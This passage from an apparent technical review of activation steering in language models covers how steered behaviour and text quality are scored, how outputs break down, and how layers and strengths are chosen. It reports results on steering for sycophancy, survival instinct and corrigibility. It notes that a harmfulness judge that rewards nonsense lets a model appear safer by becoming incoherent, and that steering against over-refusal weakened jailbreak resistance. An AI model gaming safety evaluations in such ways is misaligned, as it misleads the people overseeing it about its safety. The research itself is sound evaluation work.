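*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) measures both the effect wanted and the damage done when models are steered while summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. One of the vectors is a difference in means from 100 pairs of texts. It pushes towards simple language, or towards complex language when α is negative. At each strength, GPT-5 mini rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for simplicity, fluency and faithfulness to the source. A small classifier trained to judge reading difficulty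 also scored the summaries on its own scale, where higher means simpler.

| Strength | Simplicity (judge) | Simplicity (classifier) | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | −1.8 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.06 | −2.4 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | −1.9 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.6 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
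| 2 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | −0.8 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Someone tuning by the classifier alone would choose a strength of 2, where fluency has fallen by more than half. The judge gives the same simplicity rating at 0.5 and 1.5, but fluency is much better at 0.5. For complex language, −5 looks best by the same rating, but the summaries there are hard to read mostly because they are broken.

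### Scoring the behaviour

Multiple-choice questions are the test that needs the least computation, because they take one forward pass and no generated text. The researcher takes the log-probability of the answer letter that shows the behaviour and subtracts that of the other letter. This difference ignores how much probability the two letters have combined. Suppose "A" shows the behaviour and, with made-up numbers, an unsteered model gives "A" a probability of 0.50 and "B" 0.40. The difference is ln(0.50/0.40), or about 0.2. If strong steering leaves "A" with 0.02 and "B" with 0.001, the difference rises to ln 20, about 3.0, although the model now puts 98 per cent of its probability on tokens that don't answer the question. Recording the total probability of the valid letters would catch this, but not damage that appears later in a longer answer.

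Many researchers score free text with word lists or classifiers. One of Braun and colleagues' topic scores is the share of a summary's tokens that come from a list of typical words for the topic, so repeating those words raises it. Toxicity scores have a similar weakness, and on toxicity alone, two of the study's broken outputs would count as successes. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B strongly away from toxic language, its summary of an article on energy bills degenerated into the word "and", repeated over and over. Steering strongly toward toxic language ended in a loop of one swear word.

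Programs that check whether an answer obeys a formal rule can pass an answer whose meaning has been distorted. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which examines how models handle conflicting instructions, includes an answer steered at α = 5 that passed the automatic check, although a misplaced future tense had distorted its meaning. The researchers responded by inspecting high-scoring settings by hand.

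An aggregate score can also improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypes in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. This difference was not visible in the aggregate score.

A judge model reads the whole answer and can recognize a behaviour however it is worded, but its instructions may leave out the quality of the answer. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade answers for harmful content and instructed it to give nonsense the best possible grade. That is reasonable in a test of harmfulness, but a model can then appear safer by becoming incoherent.

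### Scoring the quality

Cross-entropy and perplexity measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Some researchers run ordinary human text through the steered model to see how far the edit has disturbed its predictions in general. Others measure the perplexity of the text that the steered model writes. This is closer to what a user sees, but a loop or a stock phrase can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) measures perplexity on answers to neutral requests because a model that answers every request with the same short refusal would look fluent.

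Perplexity also doesn't always track coherence ratings. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steers Qwen2.5 7B towards and away from personas. The coherence ratings given by GPT-4.1 mini collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. Perplexity got worse too, but didn't fully reflect this asymmetry.

Distinct-2 measures repetition by dividing the number of different pairs of neighbouring words in a text by the total number of such pairs. "The food is good the food is good" has seven pairs, four of them different, so it scores 4/7, or 0.57. In Braun and colleagues' readability test, the average score fell from 0.93 without steering to 0.84 at a strength of 1 and 0.53 at 2. A low score sometimes reflects simple language, which uses fewer words and repeats them more, rather than damage, and the measure doesn't detect fluent nonsense.

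When a good answer already exists, researchers can compare the steered text with it. Braun and colleagues use ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meanings using another model's hidden states. Neither score reliably separates damage from the change the user asked for, because a summary steered towards optimism, for example, should differ from a neutral reference.

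A judge's coherence rating catches more kinds of broken text than any of these counts, but a coherent answer may still be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compares coherence and accuracy in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, steered through sparse-autoencoder features. Answers scoring near 1 for coherence were right 30 to 35 per cent of the time, and those scoring 5 were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The correlation across individual answers was only about 0.3, so coherence accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in accuracy and can't replace a test of it. The paper treats the link as evidence that steering disrupts reasoning itself, which may be true.

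General benchmarks such as MMLU can show whether steering damages a model's other abilities, but only if the model can do the task without steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports no change in one model's MMLU score. That model had scored 22 per cent before steering, which is below chance, so the benchmark could not have shown a loss of ability. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, Gemma 2 2B scored zero on the word problems of GSM8K with and without steering, mainly because it ignored the required answer format. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates hidden states instead of adding a vector, also attributes fluctuations in scores on a small version of GSM8K to formatting.

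### Putting the two scores together

Averaging behaviour and quality separately over many answers can hide a complete failure. Suppose half of the steered answers show the behaviour but are gibberish, while the other half are fluent but unchanged. Behaviour and quality each average 50 per cent, yet no answer is both fluent and steered as intended. An evaluation therefore has to combine the two scores for each answer before averaging.

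*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) multiplies them:

score = (1/n) Σ M(rᵢ) Q(rᵢ)

Here M(rᵢ) measures the behaviour in answer rᵢ and Q(rᵢ) measures its coherence. When the aim is to remove a behaviour, 1 − M replaces M. Multiplying the averages in the readability table gives a rough idea of the effect: 0.78 without steering, 0.93 at a strength of 0.5, 0.86 at 1 and 0.38 at 2. The best strength is now 0.5, compared with 2 when using the classifier alone.

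Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, take a harmonic mean of three judge ratings, a formula they adopt from the benchmark AxBench:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score O is the harmonic mean of three ratings, each 0, 1 or 2: C for how clearly the answer expresses the concept, I for how well it addresses the instruction, and F for how fluent it is. If any rating is 0, O is 0. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an O of 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, even though their ordinary average is 1.33.

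Any such formula sets how much loss of quality a gain in behaviour is worth, and users may disagree about that. A writer generating odd story ideas can accept more damage than a hospital. Researchers can instead plot damage against behaviour for every strength and let users choose. Yang and colleagues do this for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring side effects with tests of fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and truthfulness, among other things. Both damage and effect generally grew with strength. One method raised the concept rating by 1.30 on the two-point scale in the larger model, with an average normalized loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

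Such curves also make comparisons between methods fairer. *Steerable by Design* (2026) presents a model pretrained to be steerable and compares it with a similar model steered by difference-in-means. The second model comes close to the first one's concept scores only at strengths where the quality of its output has collapsed. A table of each method's highest concept score would have made the two look similar.

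### How the text breaks

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage as the strength increases. The model first invents facts that suit the steering. In one example, Llama 3.2 1B summarized an article about the airline Finnair, which had flown over Ukraine after saying it did not. The unsteered summary reported criticism on social media. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the model wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers. The text is fluent and would count as a success if scored by a sentiment classifier.

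They also checked 25 summaries per setting by hand for contradictions of the source. For the 1B model, four summaries contradicted the source without steering, compared with nine at a sentiment strength of 1.5 and ten at −1.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the count rose from one without steering to four at 1.5 and three at −1.5. Steering the 1B model towards complex language produced seven contradictions. The samples are small, but it makes sense that steering sentiment had a larger effect than steering reading level, because a cheerful summary of bad news has to change the content, while reading level can be changed through wording alone.

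In the second stage, the model repeats words associated with the steering direction. The decline was steepest for toxicity, which safety training had taught the models to avoid. Steering alone had little effect on toxicity up to a strength of about 2, and by then the text was already becoming incoherent. There may be no strength at which steering changes this behaviour and leaves the text usable.

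Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, show how abruptly coherence can collapse. They steered Qwen3.5 27B and had GPT-4o mini rate the coherence of 313 answers from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counting as a pass. All 313 answers passed at α = 1, 63 passed at α = 3, and four passed at α = 5. The mean rating fell from 94 to 26 to 4. Some answers were repeated formatting markers or almost empty. The rate of the behaviour they were measuring fell to zero at α = 5, but hardly any answers were left in which it could appear, so the zero doesn't show that the model had returned to normal.

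Between these extremes, the answer may drift away from the question. The version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge wrote grammatical sentences, so fluency measures would not have caught the drift. Yang and colleagues rate relevance separately for this reason. When they gave the steered models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the target concept often appeared as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency fell further. A strength tuned on one kind of prompt may therefore do more damage on another, even if the behaviour score does not fall.

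### Damage that leaves the text fluent

A steered model can write normally even if it has lost knowledge or changed in other ways. Two studies from 2024 drew attention to this concern.

Stickland and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards harmlessness, adding vectors at every token in layers 2 to 22. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations with follow-up questions that GPT-4 grades. The unsteered model scored 6.53, and as they increased the size of the multiplier to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the score fell to 6.24, 6.05 and 4.67, a loss of nearly two points at the strongest setting. The share of successful attacks on the model's safety training fell only from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, measured by the judge that accepts nonsense as harmless. In a footnote, they compare the loss in some cases, about one point, to halving the compute used for pretraining, though the comparison is rough.

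Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features.

Staying within the range did not prevent off-target effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by 21.6 per cent, while a feature for immigration shifted them by only 3.9 per cent. Anthropic had labelled the features by the texts in which they were active, and these labels did not reliably predict what the features do when amplified. The tests were all multiple-choice, so they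 can't show what the steered model would write about these subjects.

Steering can damage some kinds of knowledge more than others. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge the logic of an argument regardless of whether its content is believable. Accuracy on factual questions fell sharply as steering suppressed content, while formal logic often held up better. This damage is closely related to the aim, so if a vector is meant to reduce a model's use of world knowledge, a test of that knowledge is the place to look for losses.

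Goyal and Daumé looked for damage that appears only when the input becomes difficult. They distinguish general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour under misleading or hostile prompts. In one experiment they steered models to rely on a supplied passage over their own memory. Steering with a difference-in-means vector raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed an altered passage from 35 to 52 per cent. The usual tests showed almost no damage, as accuracy on questions without a passage went from 49 to 48 per cent and the MMLU score did not fall.

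They then added passages that were on topic but irrelevant. For a question about who won the American college basketball championship in 1994, the passage named the winner in 1996. Accuracy fell from 46 to 25 per cent. All five steering methods lowered accuracy on this test in all four models, by 10 to 25 percentage points. The models had apparently learned to rely on whatever passage was there, which a test with only good passages would not detect.

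The same pattern appeared when they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. The share of these that Llama 3.1 8B answered rose from 84 to 92 per cent, and its safety score on openly harmful requests fell only from 97 to 93 per cent. Under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, the score fell from 55 to 27 per cent. Every method lowered the jailbreak score in every model, though some of the drops were small. Goyal and Daumé attribute this to disguised harmful requests having hidden states close to those of harmless ones, so that steering pushes the model to comply with both. They base this on a two-dimensional plot of hidden states, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

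### Why the reported losses differ

Other studies found less damage. Braun reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that steering at strengths of 1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* describes its largest changes on MMLU and TriviaQA as typically below 5 per cent. *Angular Steering* preserved benchmark accuracy at nearly every angle of rotation in most models, and sometimes improved it. Most of the conflict with studies that found more damage comes from differences in what researchers measured, how strongly they steered, and which model they used.

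The choice of measure matters most when a benchmark is used in place of free text. In *Steering at the Source*, MMLU scores hardly moved in either direction while judged coherence collapsed. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so a model can answer correctly and still be unable to write a good paragraph. O'Brien and colleagues found the reverse when they amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, which nearly halved the MMLU score but left the text coherent. A claim that steering preserves capabilities therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

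Steering strength explains much of the remaining variation in reported damage. Many reports of little damage come from settings that researchers chose because they did little harm. Goyal and Daumé, for example, picked strengths that balanced the target behaviour against a related one, whereas Stickland and colleagues and Cao and colleagues increased the strength until the model broke. Both kinds of result can lie on the same curve of damage against strength. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fluency is largely intact at the best strengths, around 0.4 to 0.6, but deteriorates significantly from 0.8. A paper that reported only the best setting would show almost no damage, even though increasing the strength by about a third could cause a lot.

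The average also hides large differences between models and behaviours. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports changes "typically below 5 per cent", but the MMLU scores of two of its six models changed by as much as 8.5 and 12.3 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three ways of applying a vector in Llama 3.3 70B. One kept the MMLU score within about 3 points of normal throughout. Another lost 4 points when steering for compassion and 16 when steering for honesty. The paper attributes the larger loss to the method correcting text that had nothing wrong with it, because ordinary tokens in this model fall on the dishonest side of the method's dividing line. The third lost 7 points for compassion and 13 for honesty, and at higher strengths its score could fall below chance.

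Larger models seem to tolerate steering better. Braun and colleagues found this across 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and the one clear exception in *Angular Steering* was a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. Large models can still collapse, as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did, but in that test Cao and colleagues added vectors at each of the first 16 layers, so α = 3 was a much larger intervention than it would be at one layer. Stickland and colleagues edited 21 layers at once. Damage figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing where in the model the edit was made and at how many places.

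## Choosing the layer

Adding a vector at layer l changes only what the model computes from that layer on. If l is too early, the model may not yet represent the behaviour that the vector is supposed to capture. If l is too late, few layers remain to turn the change into different text. Adding a vector of the same length also has a different effect at different depths, because hidden states usually get longer from one layer to the next.

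### Early and late layers

Panickssery and colleagues plotted the hidden states from their multiple-choice pairs along two principal components to see where a behaviour first appears. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the states for refusing and complying answers visibly separated at layer 10 but not at layer 9. For the behaviours they studied, this separation emerged about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly.

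A behaviour can also be detectable at earlier layers than those where it is easiest to steer. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs (aspect is, for example, whether an action is completed or ongoing). Their classifiers scored above 90 per cent on the embeddings, before any layer had run, but tense was easiest to steer at layers 11 to 13 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 20 to 24 of Qwen2.5 7B. A likely reason is that the embedding of a word like "drove" already carries its tense, while the model computes the tense of the next verb only in later layers.

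Very late steering has a different weakness. If the program adds αv after the last layer, only the normalization and the output matrix W remain, so apart from the rescaling, each token's score changes by a fixed amount, its entry in αWv. Steering then promotes the same words at every step, regardless of context. That may be enough to change a one-word answer, but a refusal or a polite tone requires different words at different points, and only further layers can compute which ones.

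Panickssery and colleagues also took the vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers. It still worked, even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has finished using the relevant information by then. Hidden states also get longer in later layers, which weakens the effect of a fixed-length vector, but this growth is gradual and is unlikely to explain the steep drop.

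Steering at two different layers may work through different mechanisms. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors trained to improve reasoning and tests whether adding one at an early layer shifts later activations in the same direction as the vectors trained at those later layers. The shifts were nearly perpendicular to those vectors. The vectors were trained rather than computed as a difference in means, but the result is a reason not to treat the choice of layer as a simple adjustment.

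### Why longer hidden states weaken a push

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, hidden states lengthen by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41 (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*), which compounds to nearly a factor of five. The rate varies between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3 8B and only 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B. Heimersheim and Turner also found that in some models the length falls over part of the depth.

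The growth follows from how layers write to the residual stream. If a layer adds an output f to a state h, the new squared length is

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·f + ‖f‖²

If the output f is perpendicular to the state h, the middle term is zero, so the state always gets longer. If f is 30 per cent as long as h, the state's length grows by 4.4 per cent (a factor of √1.09). Outputs that point partly along the state lengthen it faster. Heimersheim and Turner found that GPT-2 XL must produce such outputs, because perpendicular outputs alone would give much less growth than they observed.

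One guess is that models learn to write larger updates in later layers because normalization hides the state's length from each block. Without that length, a block can't easily calculate how much to subtract to erase old information, but can outweigh that information by writing something larger. A steering vector added early would be outweighed in the same way unless later layers respond to it.

The same normalization makes the angle of the push important. If a push is perpendicular to the state, it turns the state by an angle θ with

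tan θ = (length of the push) / (length of the state)

A push of length 10 turns a state of length 20 by about 27 degrees, but a state of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. After normalization, the pushed direction accounts for 45 per cent of the first state's length and 10 per cent of the second's. A push that has a strong effect at an early layer may therefore be too weak to notice at a late one.

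Difference vectors also tend to grow with depth, which partly offsets this. Klerings and colleagues measured how far hidden states extend along tense and aspect directions and found that this component grew at roughly the same rate as the states. If the vector in the example had length 30 at the later layer, it would turn the state of length 100 by 17 degrees. A vector of length 50 would turn it by the original 27 degrees.

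This compensation disappears if the user first scales every vector to length 1, as Klerings and colleagues did. The best strength then tended to rise with depth. It ranged from 5 to 25 in Llama and from 100 to 250 in Qwen, whose hidden states are generally longer.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the size of each push relative to the state:

η = |α| m / r

Here m is the length of the steering vector at the chosen layer, and r is the average length of the unsteered hidden states there. With m = 10, r = 100 and α = 2, η is 0.2. η is easier to compare across layers and models than α alone, but edits that rotate the hidden state without changing its length need a different measure.

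Even when pushes are equally strong relative to the hidden states, their effects can differ between layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the strength scales with the length of the hidden states, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The pushes at layer 24 were therefore 2.5 times as strong, and coherence collapsed. *Look Before You Steer* attributes the collapse to the stronger pushes, but the hidden states were also 2.5 times as long, so the relative push was the same. Layer 24 is 92 per cent of the way through the model, and being so close to the output probably matters too.

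### Steering at several layers

A vector added at layer 10 is still in the residual stream at layer 20, because each layer only adds to the stream. If the program steers again at layer 20, the state contains both vectors as well as everything the layers in between wrote in response to the first. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) expresses this as a recursion, which for two layers is

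x₂ = F(x₁) + α₂v₂

where x₁ is the state after the first push and F stands for the layers between the two.

Pushes that are safe on their own can therefore be too strong together. If each push has length 10 and the state has length 100, one push turns the state by 6 degrees, five in the same direction turn it by 27, and ten turn it by 45. Ten pushes perpendicular to one another would turn it by 18 degrees. These figures ignore the state's growth across layers and the layers' reactions to the pushes. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors for one behaviour are similar at neighbouring layers, so steering a block of adjacent layers will be closer to the 45-degree case.

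The accumulation can be useful. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at successive layers so that later layers can't undo the change. But *First-Order Steering* (2026) finds that steering at every layer improves control only in some models. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) suggests that steering for two traits at different layers can amplify both and make the text incoherent, whereas the model may balance them if both vectors are added at the same layer.

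Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, compared steering at one, two and three layers on six persona tasks, with α = 1 throughout. The score is the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the persona. An existing ranking method called LayerNavigator chose the layers for these results:

| Model | No steering | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
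| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 |

The third layer helped one of these models and hurt the other two, leaving the largest slightly worse than without steering.

One possible explanation is that the later vectors no longer fit, because they come from unsteered hidden states and the first push changes the states that reach the later layers. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* attributes weaker control and less coherent text to this mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch by recomputing the vectors and choosing the next layer again after each push. With LayerNavigator and three layers, this changed the average score by at most 1.3 points in any of their five models, and Llama 3B stayed at about 75. At this strength, outdated vectors don't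 seem to be the main problem, and too large a total push remains a plausible cause.

### What layer sweeps found

The most direct way to choose a layer is to try them all. Panickssery and colleagues did this for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They added each behaviour's vector at every layer in turn, with strengths of 1 and −1, and measured the effect on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions. In Llama 2 7B Chat, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect. In the 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. In both models, these layers are somewhat before the middle.

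They gave the vectors for all behaviours the same length within a layer, but let the length vary naturally between layers. They admit that using the same multiplier at every layer may have skewed the result, because a layer that looks poor at α = 1 might be the best at α = 3.

Raj reduces this risk by searching in two stages, first testing every layer at strengths 1 and −1, then testing eight strengths between −2 and 2 on the nine layers around the best one. For a 32-layer model, this takes 64 + 72 = 136 steered settings, compared with 256 for every combination. The search can still miss a good layer outside the nine. Raj also chooses the layer only by how much steering changes the behaviour, and tests general ability afterwards, so the search may pass over a layer with slightly less effect and much less damage.

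A sweep on one model is a poor guide to another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to compress a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, into a vector, so that the model can do it without seeing examples:

- A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, recorded while the model reads worked examples of the task. The program adds it to the hidden state, as in ordinary steering.
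- A task vector is a complete hidden state from a prompt with worked examples. It replaces the hidden state of a new prompt.

For both, Da Silva and colleagues searched every layer on 11 tasks. They also varied the number of heads in the function vectors from 2 to 1,024 and the strength from 0.5 to 64. The effect of layer on accuracy differed greatly between models, and some model families did not improve even after this tuning.

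The third method, DoLa, compares the token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one and favours tokens whose probability has risen. It adds no vector, and it assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually across the layers. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them. DoLa raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26 to 32 per cent in Llama 7B, from the model family its inventors had tested. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B and lowered accuracy from 44 to 39 per cent in Qwen 2 72B.

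None of these methods uses a difference in means, so the study doesn't show how much the best layer for a difference-in-means vector varies between models. Klerings and colleagues' results for tense suggest that it can vary widely, from about 40 per cent of the way through Llama to more than 70 per cent of the way through Qwen. A layer number taken from a paper on another model is therefore only a starting guess, even when converted to a fraction of the depth.

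### Ranking layers by how well the examples separate

Since a sweep has to generate and score text at every layer, Hundia and colleagues asked whether the training examples could narrow the choice in advance. They rank layers by the discriminability index d′, which Braun and colleagues had used to predict which data sets would give effective vectors. To compute it, project every training state onto the steering direction. Call the resulting numbers p⁺ for the examples with the behaviour and p⁻ for those without. Then

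d′ = |mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻)| / √(½ (var(p⁺) + var(p⁻)))

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the means are 7.8 and 2.8 and each group has a variance of 0.04, so d′ = 5/0.2 = 25. Real examples scatter far more. In Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice data, the highest d′ at any layer was roughly 5 to 10 for three of the behaviours and 1.7 to 2.5 for the other two. Doubling the length of every state doubles both the gap and the scatter, so the growth of hidden states with depth does not by itself raise d′. Computing d′ requires no further runs of the model, because building the vector already produced the states.

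The test covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The five behaviours were sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility (accepting correction or changes by developers) and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). For each behaviour and model, the full sweep of 110 runs covered layers 10 to 31 at strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Hundia and colleagues compared it with two shortcuts:

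- Steer only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes 5 runs.
- Steer separately at each of the three layers with the highest d′, which takes 15 runs, and keep the best.

They chose the settings on 50 validation questions and measured accuracy on 50 others. The outcome is the share of the full sweep's gain that a shortcut recovers:

recovered share = (accuracy at the chosen layer − accuracy without steering) / (accuracy at the best layer − accuracy without steering)

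On multiple-choice questions, the single top layer recovered a median of 83 per cent and the top three recovered 97 per cent. Some individual results were much worse, as this selection shows. The figures are the percentages of answers that match the behaviour.

| Behaviour and model | No steering | Top layer by d′ | Best of top three | Full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward, Gemma | 24 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
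| Corrigibility, Qwen | 32 | 78 | 84 | 90 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | 32 | 72 | 76 | 96 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 36 | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| Sycophancy, Llama | 86 | 82 | 82 | 88 |

In seven of the 15 combinations of behaviour and model, the top three layers matched the full sweep exactly. In six others they recovered less than 85 per cent of the gain, and for sycophancy in Llama they did worse than no steering. Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms, since one question is worth two percentage points, but the shortfall for hallucination is too large to dismiss. Hallucination was one of the behaviours with a high d′, so well-separated examples don't guarantee that the ranking will find the best layer.

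Hundia and colleagues repeated the test with free text, using 32 test prompts per behaviour. GPT-4o mini scored the behaviour and the fluency of each answer. To keep broken text from winning, they excluded any combination of layer and strength unless at least 29 of 32 answers were acceptably fluent. The results depended on which hidden states they used to build the vector:

| Hidden states used | Gain recovered by top layer (median) | Gain recovered by top three (median) |
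|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

With vectors averaged over the response, hallucination was no longer a problem, and the top three layers came within 0.05 of the best score (on a scale from 0 to 1) in every model. The top three layers did worse on survival instinct, reaching 0.50 in Llama compared with 0.76 for the full sweep, and Qwen barely responded at any layer. Vectors from the last response token were the least reliable. For corrigibility in Qwen, they reached 0.60 at the top three layers, compared with 0.93 at the best layer.

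The sweep used as the benchmark leaves out layers 0 to 9 and, in Gemma 2 9B, the last ten of 42. Hundia and colleagues also don't compare the ranking with a simpler shortcut, such as trying three layers near the middle. Their results show that 15 well-chosen runs can usually replace 110, but not how much d′ contributes to that.

### Ranking layers with the model's output matrix

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) ranks layers by a different test, the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. A_lin is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next token the highest score. Billa's rule is to steer at the layer where A_lin is highest.

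Billa tested the rule on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, with arithmetic, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies. For four of the five, the rule's chosen layer gave at least 99.7 per cent of the best layer's effect. For geography, the best layer was 22, but the rule chose layer 25, which gave only 0.1 per cent of the best layer's effect. Some of the successes rest on very little data. For example, the vector for analogies came from only three prompts with the target answer.

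The middle of the model, a common default, was the wrong place to steer these facts. When Billa steered Gemma from London towards Paris at layer 22, it continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same steering at layer 13 had no effect. Billa distinguishes three situations:

- The hidden state does not yet contain the answer, so no steering method can work.
- The state contains the answer in a form that the output matrix can't decode. Difference-in-means steering fails, though a nonlinear method might succeed.
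- The output matrix can decode the answer, and difference-in-means steering works.

For sequences such as the days of the week, a small trained network recovered 91 per cent of the answers at layer 5, while the logit lens did not reach 60 per cent until layer 20.

Billa's results show a weakness in ranking layers by separation. A simple classifier distinguished the target answers from the others with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. This is less of a problem for d′ than for accuracy, because d′ can keep rising after accuracy nears 100 per cent.

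The logit lens has a narrower use because, as Hundia and colleagues point out, it needs a known correct token, and no single token stands for sycophancy or corrigibility. Billa's second situation also can't be a general rule for behaviours, since refusal vectors work well at middle layers, including in Billa's own test on Llama 3.2 1B. Later layers can turn a push towards refusal into suitable words. A push towards a one-word fact has to point more directly at the right word, which explains why the best layers for it are so late. Neither study tests its rule on the other's tasks, so the choice between them depends mainly on whether the target is a particular token or a broader behaviour.

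### When separation picks the wrong layer

Nguyen and colleagues used separation to choose a layer for steering behaviours, and got worse results than Hundia and colleagues. They measured the gap between the two groups relative to the scatter along the steering direction, much as d′ does. Steering at the single highest-ranked layer beat steering at a randomly chosen layer in only two of five models. In Qwen2.5 3B, it lowered the average score from 64.3 per cent without steering to 61.1 per cent.

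The two studies used their rankings differently. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each of their top three layers and kept the best result. Nguyen and colleagues used α = 1 everywhere, without a trial run, and when they selected three layers, they steered at all three together. Nguyen and colleagues' test is a stricter check of the ranking, but it also underestimates layers that need a different strength.

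TopoSteer proposes ranking layers by how much the difference vectors from individual pairs of examples vary. It connects the tips of these vectors with the shortest possible network of straight lines and ranks layers higher when the network's total length is greater. In one task on Qwen2.5 3B, a version that uses only the vectors' directions selected the last three layers, 33 to 35, and scored 84.9 per cent, while LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and scored 51.6 per cent. However, the scores were based on the probability of a short answer, which favours very late steering.

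The overall evidence for TopoSteer is weaker than this case suggests. Nguyen and colleagues report that it beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons when steering all selected layers together, but they count the better of two TopoSteer versions in each comparison. The main version won seven, lost seven and tied one. W2S-Multi, a method that learns from trial runs at the candidate layers, averaged 81.3 per cent against TopoSteer's 78.9, but took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4. It is therefore safer to use rankings computed from the examples to shortlist layers for a few steered trials than to skip the trials.

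## Choosing the strength

Once a user has chosen the layer, the result depends heavily on the strength α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues presented the first mathematical analysis of this dependence at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They started with a model simple enough to solve exactly, steered it with a difference in means, and then checked whether real models behaved the same way.

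### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model has no layers. It stores one vector h for each context (the text so far), and training can set h to any value. A matrix W turns h into one score per token, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

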